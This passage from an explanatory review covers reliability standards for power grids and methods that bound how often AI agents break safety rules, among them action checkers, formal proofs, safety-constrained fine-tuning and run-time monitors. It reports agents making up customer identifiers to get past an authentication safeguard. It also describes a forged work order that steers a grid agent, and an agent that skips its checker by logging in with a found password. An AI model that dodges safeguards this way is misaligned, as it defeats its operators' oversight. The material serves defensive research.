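Before Texas adopted its rule, consultants at London Economics recommended a different measure of extreme shortages. In *Economic considerations for setting reliability standards for the wholesale power market*, a presentation filed with the utility commission, Frayer, Chung and colleagues (2023) proposed combining an average, such as expected unserved energy, with CVaR. They compared a grid that fails to supply 1% of demand in every scenario with one that fails to supply 50% of demand in 2% of scenarios. Both have the same expected unserved energy, but in the worst 5% of scenarios the first grid fails to supply 1% of demand, while the second fails to supply 20% on average. Frayer and colleagues argue that customers would care about the difference, since people routinely pay more for insurance than their average loss.

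The duration limit that Texas chose has the usual weakness of a chance constraint. It restricts how often shortages last more than 12 hours, but not how much longer they last. If a 71-hour shortage like that of 2021 happened once every 125 years and there were no others, the grid would pass, because shortages over 12 hours would occur in only 0.8% of years and the limit allows 1%. But a grid with a 13-hour shortage once every 90 years would fail, at 1.1%. If Texas instead limited CVaR, by requiring the longest shortages in the worst 1% of years to average at most 12 hours, a 71-hour shortage could happen no more than about once every 590 years.

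The threshold is easier to defend for magnitude, because the harm changes in kind once operators can no longer rotate the outages. But the size of the shortage beyond M still matters, since a shortage 100 MW over M leaves far fewer customers without power than one 10,000 MW over.

Brazil already uses CVaR. According to Frayer and colleagues, it adopted several criteria in December 2019, following a drought in 2015:

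- In the worst 1% of scenarios, average unserved energy over a year must not exceed 5% of demand.
- In the worst 5% of scenarios, average unserved energy in a month must not exceed 5% of that month's peak demand.
- In the worst 10% of scenarios, the average marginal cost of running the system in a month must stay below a set threshold.
- At most 5% of scenarios may have any unserved energy at all.

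The last of these is a chance constraint, so Brazil limits both how often shortages happen and how bad the worst ones are. The cost criterion can also show a need for new supply before a shortage appears in the model, because the system gets expensive to run as power becomes scarce.

Australia has used expected unserved energy for years, with a limit of 0.002% of demand. Its Reliability Panel, which reviews the standard, proposed a weighted sum in 2022:

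R = w × EUE + (1 − w) × CVaR

Here EUE is expected unserved energy and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives the existing measure, and a lower weight emphasizes the worst outcomes more. With w at 0.5 and the tail set to the worst 5% of scenarios, the two grids in the London Economics example would score 1% and 10.5%. The panel intended to introduce the measure in 2028 but had not decided how to choose w or link the measure to market prices. In March 2024, Stenclik reported that Australia was still considering a tail measure and had tightened its existing limit in the meantime.

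The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans for the US Northwest, preferred thresholds. Its provisional standard from 2024 limits the average number of shortages and sets 97.5th-percentile limits on the length of a shortage, the largest hourly shortfall and the energy lost in a year. The grid may exceed each of these last three limits in at most one year in 40, so they are chance constraints like Texas's, but they allow violations more often.

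CVaR's practical drawback is that it depends on the part of the distribution planners know least about. Stenclik warns that both VaR and CVaR are imprecise for shortages because extreme events are rare and the climate is changing. In EPRI's study of a future Texas grid with more renewable energy, nearly half of all simulated shortages fell on three days of a 40-year weather record. On two days in that record, a shortage was certain. The CVaR would be very different if such weather returned every 20 years rather than every 100, and planners can't tell which is right from 40 years of records.

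Some planners therefore add stress tests, which don't need a probability. Tri-State, a power supplier in Colorado, first checks a plan against the one-day-in-ten-years standard, then tests it in specified extreme weather, with separate limits on hours of shortage and on unserved energy. This brings back a worst-case rule, with a list of weather events in place of N-1's list of equipment failures. It has the same weakness as N-1 because someone has to choose the list. Stenclik advises planners to use rare but credible events, since preparing for implausible ones would waste money.

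### Chance constraints in daily operation

Operators can also apply a chance constraint to the flow on a power line. They use a calculation called optimal power flow to find the cheapest way to set each generator's output while keeping the network within its limits. The chance-constrained version also allows for errors in the forecasts of demand, wind and sun.

The earlier example of a city with two 200 MW lines and an expensive 100 MW power station shows how this works. To pass N-1, the city must import no more than 200 MW. Suppose rooftop solar panels have reduced its forecast demand from 300 MW to 270 MW, but the forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 MW. If e is the error and g the station's output, the requirement is:

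P(270 + e − g > 200) ≤ ε

For a normal distribution, this becomes g ≥ 70 + 10z, where z is 1.64 for a tolerance of 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The chance constraint turns into an ordinary limit with a safety margin, which is why operators can solve it with familiar methods. If the station's power costs $50 per MWh more than imports, the choices are:

| Rule | Station output | Extra cost per hour | Hours in which imports exceed 200 MW |
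|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore forecast errors | 70 MW | $3,500 | 50% |
| Tolerance of 5% | 86 MW | $4,320 | 5% |
| Tolerance of 1% | 93 MW | $4,660 | 1% |
| Withstand any error up to 30 MW | 100 MW | $5,000 | 0.13% |

An operator who uses only the central forecast loses N-1 security half the time. Spending $820 an hour removes most of that risk, and further reductions cost more per percentage point. Even the worst-case plan fails occasionally, because forecast errors can exceed 30 MW.

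Exceeding 200 MW causes an overload only if one of the lines also fails. If each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per hour in calm weather, as assumed earlier, a 1% tolerance leads to an overload in about two hours per million. The figure would be higher if a cloudy front both increased the error and brought a storm.

European rules for operating reserves, the spare capacity that operators keep ready, combine a worst-case condition with a chance constraint. The worst-case condition requires enough reserves to cover a reference incident, such as the loss of a very large power station, and the chance constraint requires enough to cover imbalances between supply and demand for a set percentage of the time. An operator must hold the larger of the two amounts, so a rare but foreseeable loss stays covered even when ordinary forecast errors are small.

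## Can a worst-case guarantee be given for an AI agent?

A worst-case guarantee for an AI agent can't come from testing every case, as an N-1 check does, because nobody can list everything the agent might read. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within safe limits in every situation allowed by a model of its surroundings. Others let the agent propose any action and use ordinary software to check each one before it takes effect. These checks already work in narrow settings, but proofs for AI systems that run physical infrastructure are still mostly a research aim.

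### The case for proof

Dalrymple argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids. The argument starts with the weaknesses of testing, which covers only a tiny fraction of the situations that can arise. An AI controller might pass every test for equipment failures in different kinds of weather, then fail when a transformer overheats in a heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Patching each failure can also create new ones. For example, a rule against shutting down power plants when demand is high may block an emergency shutdown that the grid needs.

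His alternative is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that he launched at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. As he described it in 2025, the method has five steps:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of one setting, such as a particular power grid.
2. They write a safety specification, which turns requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations.
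3. An AI system produces a controller for that setting, along with a proof that the controller will meet the specification under every condition in the model.
4. A separate program checks the proof, and operators deploy the controller only if the proof is valid.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor checks that the real grid still matches the model.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) explains that proofs are hard to find but can be checked mechanically with little computation. Nobody therefore has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. Dalrymple and others call the general approach of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier "guaranteed safe AI".

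The approach allows some risk. Dalrymple's example of a high standard is nuclear power, where he says systems must often have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. This is a probabilistic guarantee, with a tolerance (1 in 10,000) and a unit of exposure (a year). Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan of May 2026, also gives an upper limit on the probability of harm as an example of a specification.

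A proof can therefore support either a worst-case or a probabilistic guarantee, but it provides different evidence from testing. A developer who tests an agent on 1,000 tasks can state a confidence level, but learns little about conditions outside the tests. A proof has no sampling error, but its conclusion is guaranteed only if all its assumptions are true.

### What has happened to Safeguarded AI

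ARIA has changed the programme a great deal since Dalrymple made his case for grids. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to spend £18 million on developing specialised AI to write models and proofs, and put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the same abilities anyway.

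ARIA then moved its demonstrations from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, but ARIA cancelled the second round of funding that was to follow. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann writes that the programme originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed through verified "gatekeepers", but that timely international agreement now looks less likely. She still wants to extend the work to energy and transport as the tools mature.

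Software is a more promising place to start, partly because engineers have already proved substantial programs correct. A US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break. The obstacle has been the labour required. Ammann reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code.

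AI is reducing the work needed to prove software correct. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That specification fits in one sentence and describes only what happens inside a computer. A specification for a power grid would be longer and would have to describe physical events too.

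By December 2026, ARIA was inviting proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page for security software with machine-checked proofs, but had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its work on physical systems has produced useful groundwork, such as mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, but Dalrymple's grid example has lost the follow-up funding that might have turned it into a full demonstration. Other researchers have not produced such a demonstration either. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed agents in power systems, vehicles, high-performance computing and communication networks, and found that all four fields made limited use of formal verification together with monitoring during operation.

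### Checking each action before it takes effect

A developer doesn't need to prove anything about the AI model if the agent can act only through a checker. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, built one for grid agents. Suppose a forged work order tells an agent to switch off a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. The agent has no direct control over the equipment, so its command goes through these steps:

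1. The agent fills in a command from a fixed menu: change a generator's output, switch off a line, shed some of the load at one place, or do nothing.
2. The checker confirms that the command is well formed, for example that the line exists.
3. It applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state and calculates the new power flows.
4. It checks that the network is still in one piece, that lines and generators are within their limits, and that load shedding stays within set budgets, including one for critical customers.
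5. If the command passes, the checker releases it. Otherwise nothing happens, and a human operator gets a list of the limits that the command would have broken.

The forged work order leads to a valid command, so the command passes step 2. It fails step 4 if switching off the line would overload another line.

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the coded limits, given three assumptions: every command goes through the checker, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the calculation predicts the relevant flows exactly. The proof is a few lines long because it follows almost directly from the rule for releasing commands. It assumes nothing about the AI model, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker writes everything the agent reads.

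Rafy tested the checker on a standard model grid with 20 lines. A random generator stood in for the agent. Under simulated attack, it proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials.

| Safeguard | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check of the command's format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| Simulation of each command (TwinGridShield) | 0 |

Rafy acknowledges that the zero is less impressive than it looks. It mainly confirms that the software follows its own rule, because the checker used the same calculation that had determined which commands counted as unsafe. The 421 isn't evidence about real language models, because Rafy chose how often the generator would misbehave. The comparison with the text filter is more informative. The filter checks for signs of an attack and misses attacks that are worded differently, while the checker evaluates only what the command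 would do.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) provides better evidence that the protection doesn't depend on the model. The researchers put an enforcement layer around an agent that supports staff in a transmission control room. The layer's four safety rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out every action that should have required approval without getting it.

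These guarantees fail if the agent can act without going through the checker. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves properties of a similar boundary around an agent, excludes from its guarantee anything that bypasses the boundary, including direct network access, operating system flaws and hardware faults. In the customer records example, a checker on the agent's database tool can't prevent deletions if the agent can find an administrator's password and log in directly.

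### Which rules can software check?

A checker needs rules that software can evaluate. Dantas and colleagues give the example of an agent that must authenticate before it opens data. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, this becomes:

G(¬authenticated ⇒ ¬access)

G means "at every point", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". The formula forbids access at any point where the agent is not authenticated. A rule that a person must approve irreversible actions can take the same form, once someone has listed which actions are irreversible. Software can check some rules before an agent runs. In one study they reviewed, more than half of 18 agent workflows failed a rule requiring human approval, and each check took less than a second.

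Other rules resist this treatment:

| Rule | What software can check |
|---|---|
| Keep every line within its rating | The predicted flow against the rating |
| Get approval before deleting records | Whether an authorised person has approved this deletion |
| Pay no invoice above $1,000 | The amount |
| Don't mislead customers | Particular false statements, if the true facts are on file |
| Do no harm | Particular harms that someone has listed |

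"Do no harm" cannot be translated into a fixed set of equations because what counts as harm depends on the circumstances. Cutting power to a neighbourhood is harmful on an ordinary day but may be the right decision when it prevents a larger blackout. A developer can forbid the agent to cut power to hospitals, but cannot prove that a list of such prohibitions covers everything people mean by harm.

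Developers can instead train a model on principles written in ordinary English, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. Dantas and colleagues point out that such principles may conflict, and that nobody can prove whether the model complies with any one of them. *Containment Verification* excludes truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation because enforcing them requires interpreting what the agent says, which a check on its actions doesn't do. Such a check can stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the company, for example, but it can't stop the agent from misleading a colleague.

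Even a rule that software could check may be mistranslated into formal logic. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 44% of requirements into temporal logic. Letting users clarify ambiguous wording raised this to 86%, which still left about one in seven wrong. *Containment Verification* describes another failure, in which a proof passes all the automatic checks although part of its safety condition accidentally rules nothing out.

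As with N-1, the guarantee covers only what is on the list. Rafy's checker leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it could have approved every command in a sequence like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

### When the checker's data are wrong

Rafy also tested the checker with inaccurate information about the grid. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the checker approved.

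| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | Real line ratings this much lower than listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out because some loads are overstated and others understated, but errors in the ratings all make the grid look stronger than it is.

The earlier example of a city with two 200 MW lines and a 100 MW power station shows how hard this is to fix. The city uses 300 MW. If each line can really carry only 160 MW, a checker that uses the listed ratings will approve importing 200 MW, and the loss of one line will then overload the other. An operator who suspects this could tell the checker to assume 160 MW. But even with the power station at full output, the city needs to import 200 MW, so no plan that serves everyone would pass. The operator would have to cut off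 40 MW of demand in advance to protect against an error that may not exist.

Checking an agent with a second program doesn't automatically help. Xia (2026) points out in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that a checker can be wrong along with the agent if both rely on the same data.

Critics of provable safety think this problem undermines the whole approach. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a developer with a proof still has to convince people that the model matches the real world. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data. Dickson therefore advises extreme scepticism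 about claims that proofs will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2026), Ammann calls these the two most substantive critiques she knows of. She accepts part of the argument, writing that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting those right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". She proposes making them easier to examine. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people can concentrate on the specification and assumptions, using tools that look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She also wants models that can represent uncertainty, including cases where nobody knows the probabilities, so that a proof need not assume a single exact description of the world. Monitoring would then show when reality departs from the model.

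This is a reasonable answer for slow changes, such as a line whose rating falls as it ages, but it works less well for sudden events. In Spain, the final collapse took less than 90 seconds, so an alarm raised when the grid stopped matching the model would have left operators almost no time to respond.

Other advocates of proof argue that ordinary engineering standards will not be enough once AI systems attack infrastructure, because an attacker can search for a case that the tests missed. This is a strong argument for proving software secure, but a weaker one for a physical grid, where the attacker can also search for places where the model of the grid is wrong.

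### Harm from permitted actions

A checker that looks at each action separately can approve a harmful series of them. If an agent may pay invoices of up to $1,000, it could pay 50 false invoices of $900 each and lose $45,000. A limit on the running total would prevent this. Other combinations are harder to foresee. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may both be part of the agent's job, but together they can leak the file. The developer could forbid outside emails after the agent has read such a file, but would have to anticipate the combination to write that rule.

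Checking every sequence of actions in advance quickly becomes impossible as the sequences get longer. If an agent can choose from 20 actions at each step, there are 3.2 million sequences of five actions and about 10 trillion of ten. Dantas and colleagues report that current systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software-engineering task may take more than 100. They also found that most checks made while an agent is running cover only one step or a short period ahead.

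Blocking an action also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true on a power grid. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested this kind of check on a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator. The checker simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if it predicted that a line would exceed 98% of its limit. In the hardest tests, a line failed at the start of each run.

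| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50 | 121% |
| Checker | 158 | 114% |
| Checker and two-level controller | 200 | 85% |

The checker more than tripled the average survival time, but the peak loading was still above 100%, probably because the failed line had already put the grid in danger and blocking the controller's bad choices didn't remove the overload. The grid stayed within its limits only when Malik also used a better controller, which made broader decisions about the network and rarely needed correcting. On a larger grid without a forced failure, the controller with no checker did about as well as the full system. Both completed all 200 steps, with peak loadings of 88% and 87%.

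A worst-case guarantee of this kind therefore covers what the agent does, not what happens to the grid. The difference rarely matters for an agent that handles records or payments, because a payment that doesn't go out can usually wait. But if an agent has to respond to a failing power line, its developer also needs a safe backup action and a proof that it will be available.

### How much usefulness is lost?

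An agent that never acts will satisfy almost any list of prohibitions. A strict checker may leave an agent safe but unable to do its job.

The clearest warning comes from the τ-bench experiment described earlier, in which a safeguard blocked most unsafe actions but agents rarely completed tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues explain that when the safeguard blocked the direct route, agents made up customer identifiers to get past authentication. The safeguard often blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept trying new ones instead of finishing the task. The experiment used two fairly small open models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the finding's certainty as very low.

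Other results are much better. Agent-C, another system in their review, steers the model towards a permitted alternative instead of only blocking the forbidden action. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and raised the model's task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The control-room agent of Mylonas and colleagues completed 93.7% of its tasks with the enforcement layer in place, and the layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds of delay.

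How much a worst-case guarantee limits an agent's usefulness seems to depend largely on whether the agent has a permitted way to reach its goal. An agent in a control room with a small set of approved tools usually has one. A customer-service agent may face a request that the rules don't allow at all. It then needs a way to refuse or to hand the case to a person; otherwise, it may keep looking for a way around the checker.

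## Can a limit on violations be built into an AI system?

The checkers in the previous section need rules that software can evaluate as yes or no. Deciding whether a reply is harmful or a file is confidential often takes judgement, and the classifiers that make these judgements are sometimes wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to build probabilistic limits into AI systems, either while training the model or while the agent runs. This is possible, but the limit applies to a quantity the system can calculate, such as the training loss on a set of examples. That quantity can be very different from the rate of harmful actions in use.

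### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Companies often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. This can weaken its earlier safety training, even when the new examples are harmless. A common defence is to penalise the model if it gets worse, on average, on a set of prompts paired with safe answers. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) replaces the average with a chance constraint.

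Entesari and Fazlyab measure the loss on each safety example as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the safe answer. Let Δ be the increase in this loss since fine-tuning began. Suppose that, out of 100 examples, Δ is −0.1 on 90 and 0.9 on the other ten. The average Δ is zero, so the model satisfies a limit on the average, but in those ten examples the safe answer is only about 41% as likely as it was before fine-tuning. They also prove that an average can hide such failures even when no other examples improve.

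Their constraint, in the notation used earlier, is:

share of safety examples with Δ > t ≤ ε

With t set at 0.1 and the tolerance ε at 5%, the safe answer can become more than about 10% less likely in at most one example in 20.

Training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A count of violations gives no such direction, because an example with Δ at 0.30 still counts as one violation after a small improvement to 0.29. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a score that rises smoothly:

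score = max(1 + β(Δ − t), 0)

With β at 10, the score is 0 for an example that hasn't got worse, 0.5 when Δ is 0.05, 1 when it is 0.1 and 9 when it is 0.9. Every example over the limit scores more than 1 and no example scores below 0, so an average score of at most 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of the examples are over the limit. The score is cautious, because a model can fail even when no example is close to the limit. This would happen if every example got worse by 0.01, which would make the average score 0.1.

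Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw ten examples of the new job and ten safety examples.
2. Calculate the ordinary step, which improves performance on the job fastest.
3. Calculate how much this step would raise the average safety score.
4. If the score would rise no faster than the remaining room allows, take the step unchanged.
5. Otherwise, subtract just enough of the part that raises the score.

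Suppose a model with two parameters is exactly at the limit, and only changes to the first parameter affect the safety score. The ordinary step would raise the first parameter by 2 and the second by 1. The corrected step leaves the first unchanged and still raises the second by 1, so the model keeps learning where the job and the safety examples don't conflict.

The model is certain to stay within the limit only if these calculations use the whole safety set. Small batches give noisy estimates, since one example over the limit in a batch of ten counts as 10%. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest aiming for a slightly stricter limit to allow for this noise. The method also roughly doubles the time per training step.

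### How well the fine-tuning method worked

Entesari and Fazlyab tested two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (4 and 9 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers labelled for safety. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were harmful answers, and the rest came from an ordinary task (classifying the sentiment of a text, sorting news stories or solving school maths problems). Finally, they gave the model 700 new harmful prompts and used another AI model to decide which replies were harmful.

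The maths task was the hardest test. Each cell below shows the share of harmful replies, followed by the share of maths problems solved.

| Method | Qwen 4B | Qwen 9B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on maths | 35%, 17% | 55%, 25% | 79%, 18% |
| No defence | 64%, 63% | 68%, 30% | 89%, 36% |
| SafeLoRA (patches the model afterwards) | 36%, 14% | 50%, 26% | 78%, 17% |
| SafeGrad (also corrects each step) | 50%, 54% | 61%, 32% | 82%, 36% |
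| Chance constraint | 36%, 27% | 55%, 33% | 79%, 27% |

The chance constraint kept harmful replies at about their starting level, and the models learned more maths than they did with SafeLoRA. On the sentiment task, when the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 50%, the smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful replies rose only from 31% to 34% with the constraint, compared with a rise from 43% to 55% without a defence.

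The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that the method is consistently better than the alternatives. On the larger Qwen model, SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful replies than the chance constraint in all three tasks. It also did better on the worst replies, which are the main reason for using a chance constraint. The 90th percentile of the harm scores was 0.78 before fine-tuning. It rose to between 0.82 and 0.86 with the chance constraint, but stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 with SafeLoRA.

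The 5% tolerance refers to the share of safety examples on which the loss rises too far, so a model can meet it and still give harmful replies to 79% of harmful prompts. Llama was already at 79% before the maths training, because its initial safety training had actually raised the figure from 55%. The constraint only limits how much worse the model gets during the maths training.

Changing the tolerance also had little effect on the share of harmful replies. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied it from 1% to 20% on the smaller Qwen model, the share stayed between 30% and 32%. They present this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means a developer could not use the tolerance to choose a rate of harmful replies. The tests covered only text replies, not an agent's use of tools.

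### CVaR as a training limit

Entesari and Fazlyab write that chance constraints and related tools reached machine learning mainly through risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, and cite 2018 work by Chow and colleagues on percentile limits. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually to maximise its average reward. A developer can also require the CVaR of the loss in a run to stay below a limit. The probability then refers to runs in the training environment.

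With the formula given earlier, a system can be trained to reduce its CVaR, but only the worst runs contribute to this training. With a tolerance of 1% and batches of 1,000 runs, that is about ten runs per batch. Training is therefore slow and noisy, and it fails for very rare disasters. If an agent wipes a database in 1 in 10,000 runs, about 90% of batches contain no such run.

The fine-tuning method above turns out to impose a CVaR limit as well. If the reserve a is set at t − 1/β, the requirement that the average score be at most ε can be rearranged as:

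a + (1/ε) × (average of max(Δ − a, 0)) ≤ t

The CVaR formula minimises the expression on the left side, so the CVaR of Δ can't exceed that expression and is at most t. With the settings in the experiments, a is zero, so the constraint limits the average increase in loss over the worst 5% of safety examples to 0.1, as well as limiting how many examples exceed 0.1. The score therefore rejects the earlier case of ten examples that each got worse by 0.9, and would reject even one such example in 100. A plain chance constraint with a 5% tolerance would accept the single bad example, however much worse it got.

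### Choosing an output that is probably safe

A developer can also apply the limit after the model has produced its options. In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) add an optimisation step that picks the best available output among those that satisfy:

P(the output breaks the rule, given the classifier's verdict) ≤ ε

For a chatbot, the classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the framework estimates its error rates from examples with known labels, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a violation given each output.

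Suppose 2% of candidate replies are harmful, and the classifier passes 5% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it passes 100 harmful ones and 88,200 harmless ones. About 0.11% of the replies it passes are therefore harmful, which meets a tolerance of 0.2%. But if 20% of candidate replies were harmful, the figure would be 1.4%. The user has to give the framework the share of candidate replies that are harmful, so a bad guess can invalidate the guarantee.

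The system also trains on the labelled examples, which makes its error rates on them look too low. Kim and colleagues address this with what they call conservative testing. It counts a harmful example as passed if any classifier output within a set distance of the actual one would have passed it, and a harmless example as passed only if every output within that distance would have. If this changes the two pass rates in the example to 10% and 80%, the estimated risk rises to about 0.25%, and the system has to choose a different reply.

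Kim and colleagues prove that this gives a valid upper limit if the distance is large enough. The required distance depends on how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input, and on how closely the labelled examples resemble real inputs. An attacker would look for inputs unlike the examples. Low tolerances need a lot of data, because the required number of examples is inversely proportional to the tolerance. They tried the framework on production planning, a simulated robot and chatbot replies, and report that at the lowest tolerances it was up to several orders of magnitude safer than existing methods.

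### Adding up uncertain evidence before an action

An agent's next action may depend on several uncertain facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to send an outside service some text based on two earlier messages. A classifier estimates the probability that the text reveals confidential information at 45% for the first message and 25% for the second. A checker that applies a 50% limit to each message separately would let the agent send the text.

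The probability that at least one message is confidential depends on how the two are related. It is 45% if the second is confidential only when the first is, about 59% if they are independent, and 70% if they are never both confidential. The method uses the highest probability consistent with what is known, so with a limit of 50% it blocks the action. This is a distributionally robust constraint, applied to a single tool call given what the agent has done so far.

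An exact calculation has to cover every combination of facts, and 30 uncertain facts have more than a billion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks the facts only singly and in pairs. It never underestimates the risk but may overestimate it, so the agent sometimes can't take a harmless action. In their tests on agents that use tools and command lines, the method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier ones.

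The guarantee assumes that an attacker can't influence when the classifiers fail, which is doubtful for an agent that reads email from strangers. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving the classifiers only trusted inputs or training them to resist manipulation, but they leave testing the assumption to others.

### Predicting violations from past behaviour

Some violations build up over several harmless steps. A household agent can turn on the stove and later leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel, and neither action is dangerous by itself. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict such violations early enough to prevent them:

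1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. Software records the agent's behaviour and counts how often it moves from one state to another. In one example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184 cases, so the model gives this step a probability of about 17%.
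3. From these probabilities, the software calculates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state from each other state.
4. While the agent works, ProbGuard finds its current state and intervenes if the predicted violation probability is above a chosen limit.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in simulated homes with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its instructions.

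| Response | Limit on predicted violation probability | Tasks with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 70% | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 50% | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Warn | 10% | 14% | 48% |

Warnings reduced violations by about 65% while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. Dantas and colleagues repeat this figure for run-time monitoring in their review, so the review is not separate confirmation. With a limit of 10%, 14% of tasks still had a violation, because the agent could ignore the warning. Stopping the agent was safer, but at the strictest limit at least 87% of tasks were left unfinished, though without a violation.

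The predictions are also rough. *Pro2Guard* (2025), an earlier version of the work, advertised statistical safety guarantees, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the 30 recorded runs they used per task are too few to support such a guarantee. For the household tasks, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the prediction is within ten percentage points of the truth. Even then, the prediction could be off by as much as the strictest limit they tested, which was 10%.

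A strict limit can make a monitor look better than it is. In a driving simulator, the monitor ProbGuard warned of collisions up to 38.66 seconds ahead when set to raise an alarm at a predicted violation probability above 30%, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. Raising the limit to 70% removed the false alarms, but the average warning before a collision fell to 12.57 seconds in one scenario and 0.34 seconds in another.

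ProbGuard also assumes that what the agent does next depends only on its current state. If the expert leaves out an important fact, such as whether the agent has already read a confidential file, the prediction can be badly wrong no matter how many runs the developer records.

ProbGuard's model stays fixed once the agent is in use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating the model as the agent works, to follow changes in the agent's behaviour. Software converts each tool call into a move between states, revises the probabilities and recalculates the chance of success or failure. It can then alert a person or trigger an automatic response when a figure passes a set limit. In a demonstration on an agent that fixes software bugs, the software calculated figures including the chance of a successful fix and the expected number of attempts. The paper is a proof of concept and gives no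 figures for violations prevented. Just after a change in behaviour, when its predictions matter most, an updating model would also have little data about the new behaviour.

### Combining guarantees from several layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that a staff member asks to visit three residents and bring water if needed.

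- The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The second layer checks whether current conditions are among those approved for the robot. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The third layer controls the robot's movements. It limits the force of the arm when handing over a glass and stops the robot if someone steps in front of it.

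Each layer's checks are guaranteed to succeed with a certain probability, provided that the previous layer has worked correctly. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 16 agents averaged 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote but only 30.4% for the safety of what they did. They accept that this result fits their argument but does not prove it. They also acknowledge that one program could carry out all three stages, so their claim is about the number of separate checks. An agent that only handles records may need very little from the third stage.

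The simplest way to combine the layers' guarantees is to add their failure probabilities, as for joint limits. If each of the three layers works in 99% of runs, all three work in at least 97%. A more exact method is to multiply the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works when the first does, and then by the probability that the third works when the first two do. If these probabilities are 99%, 98% and 97%, all three layers work in about 94% of runs.

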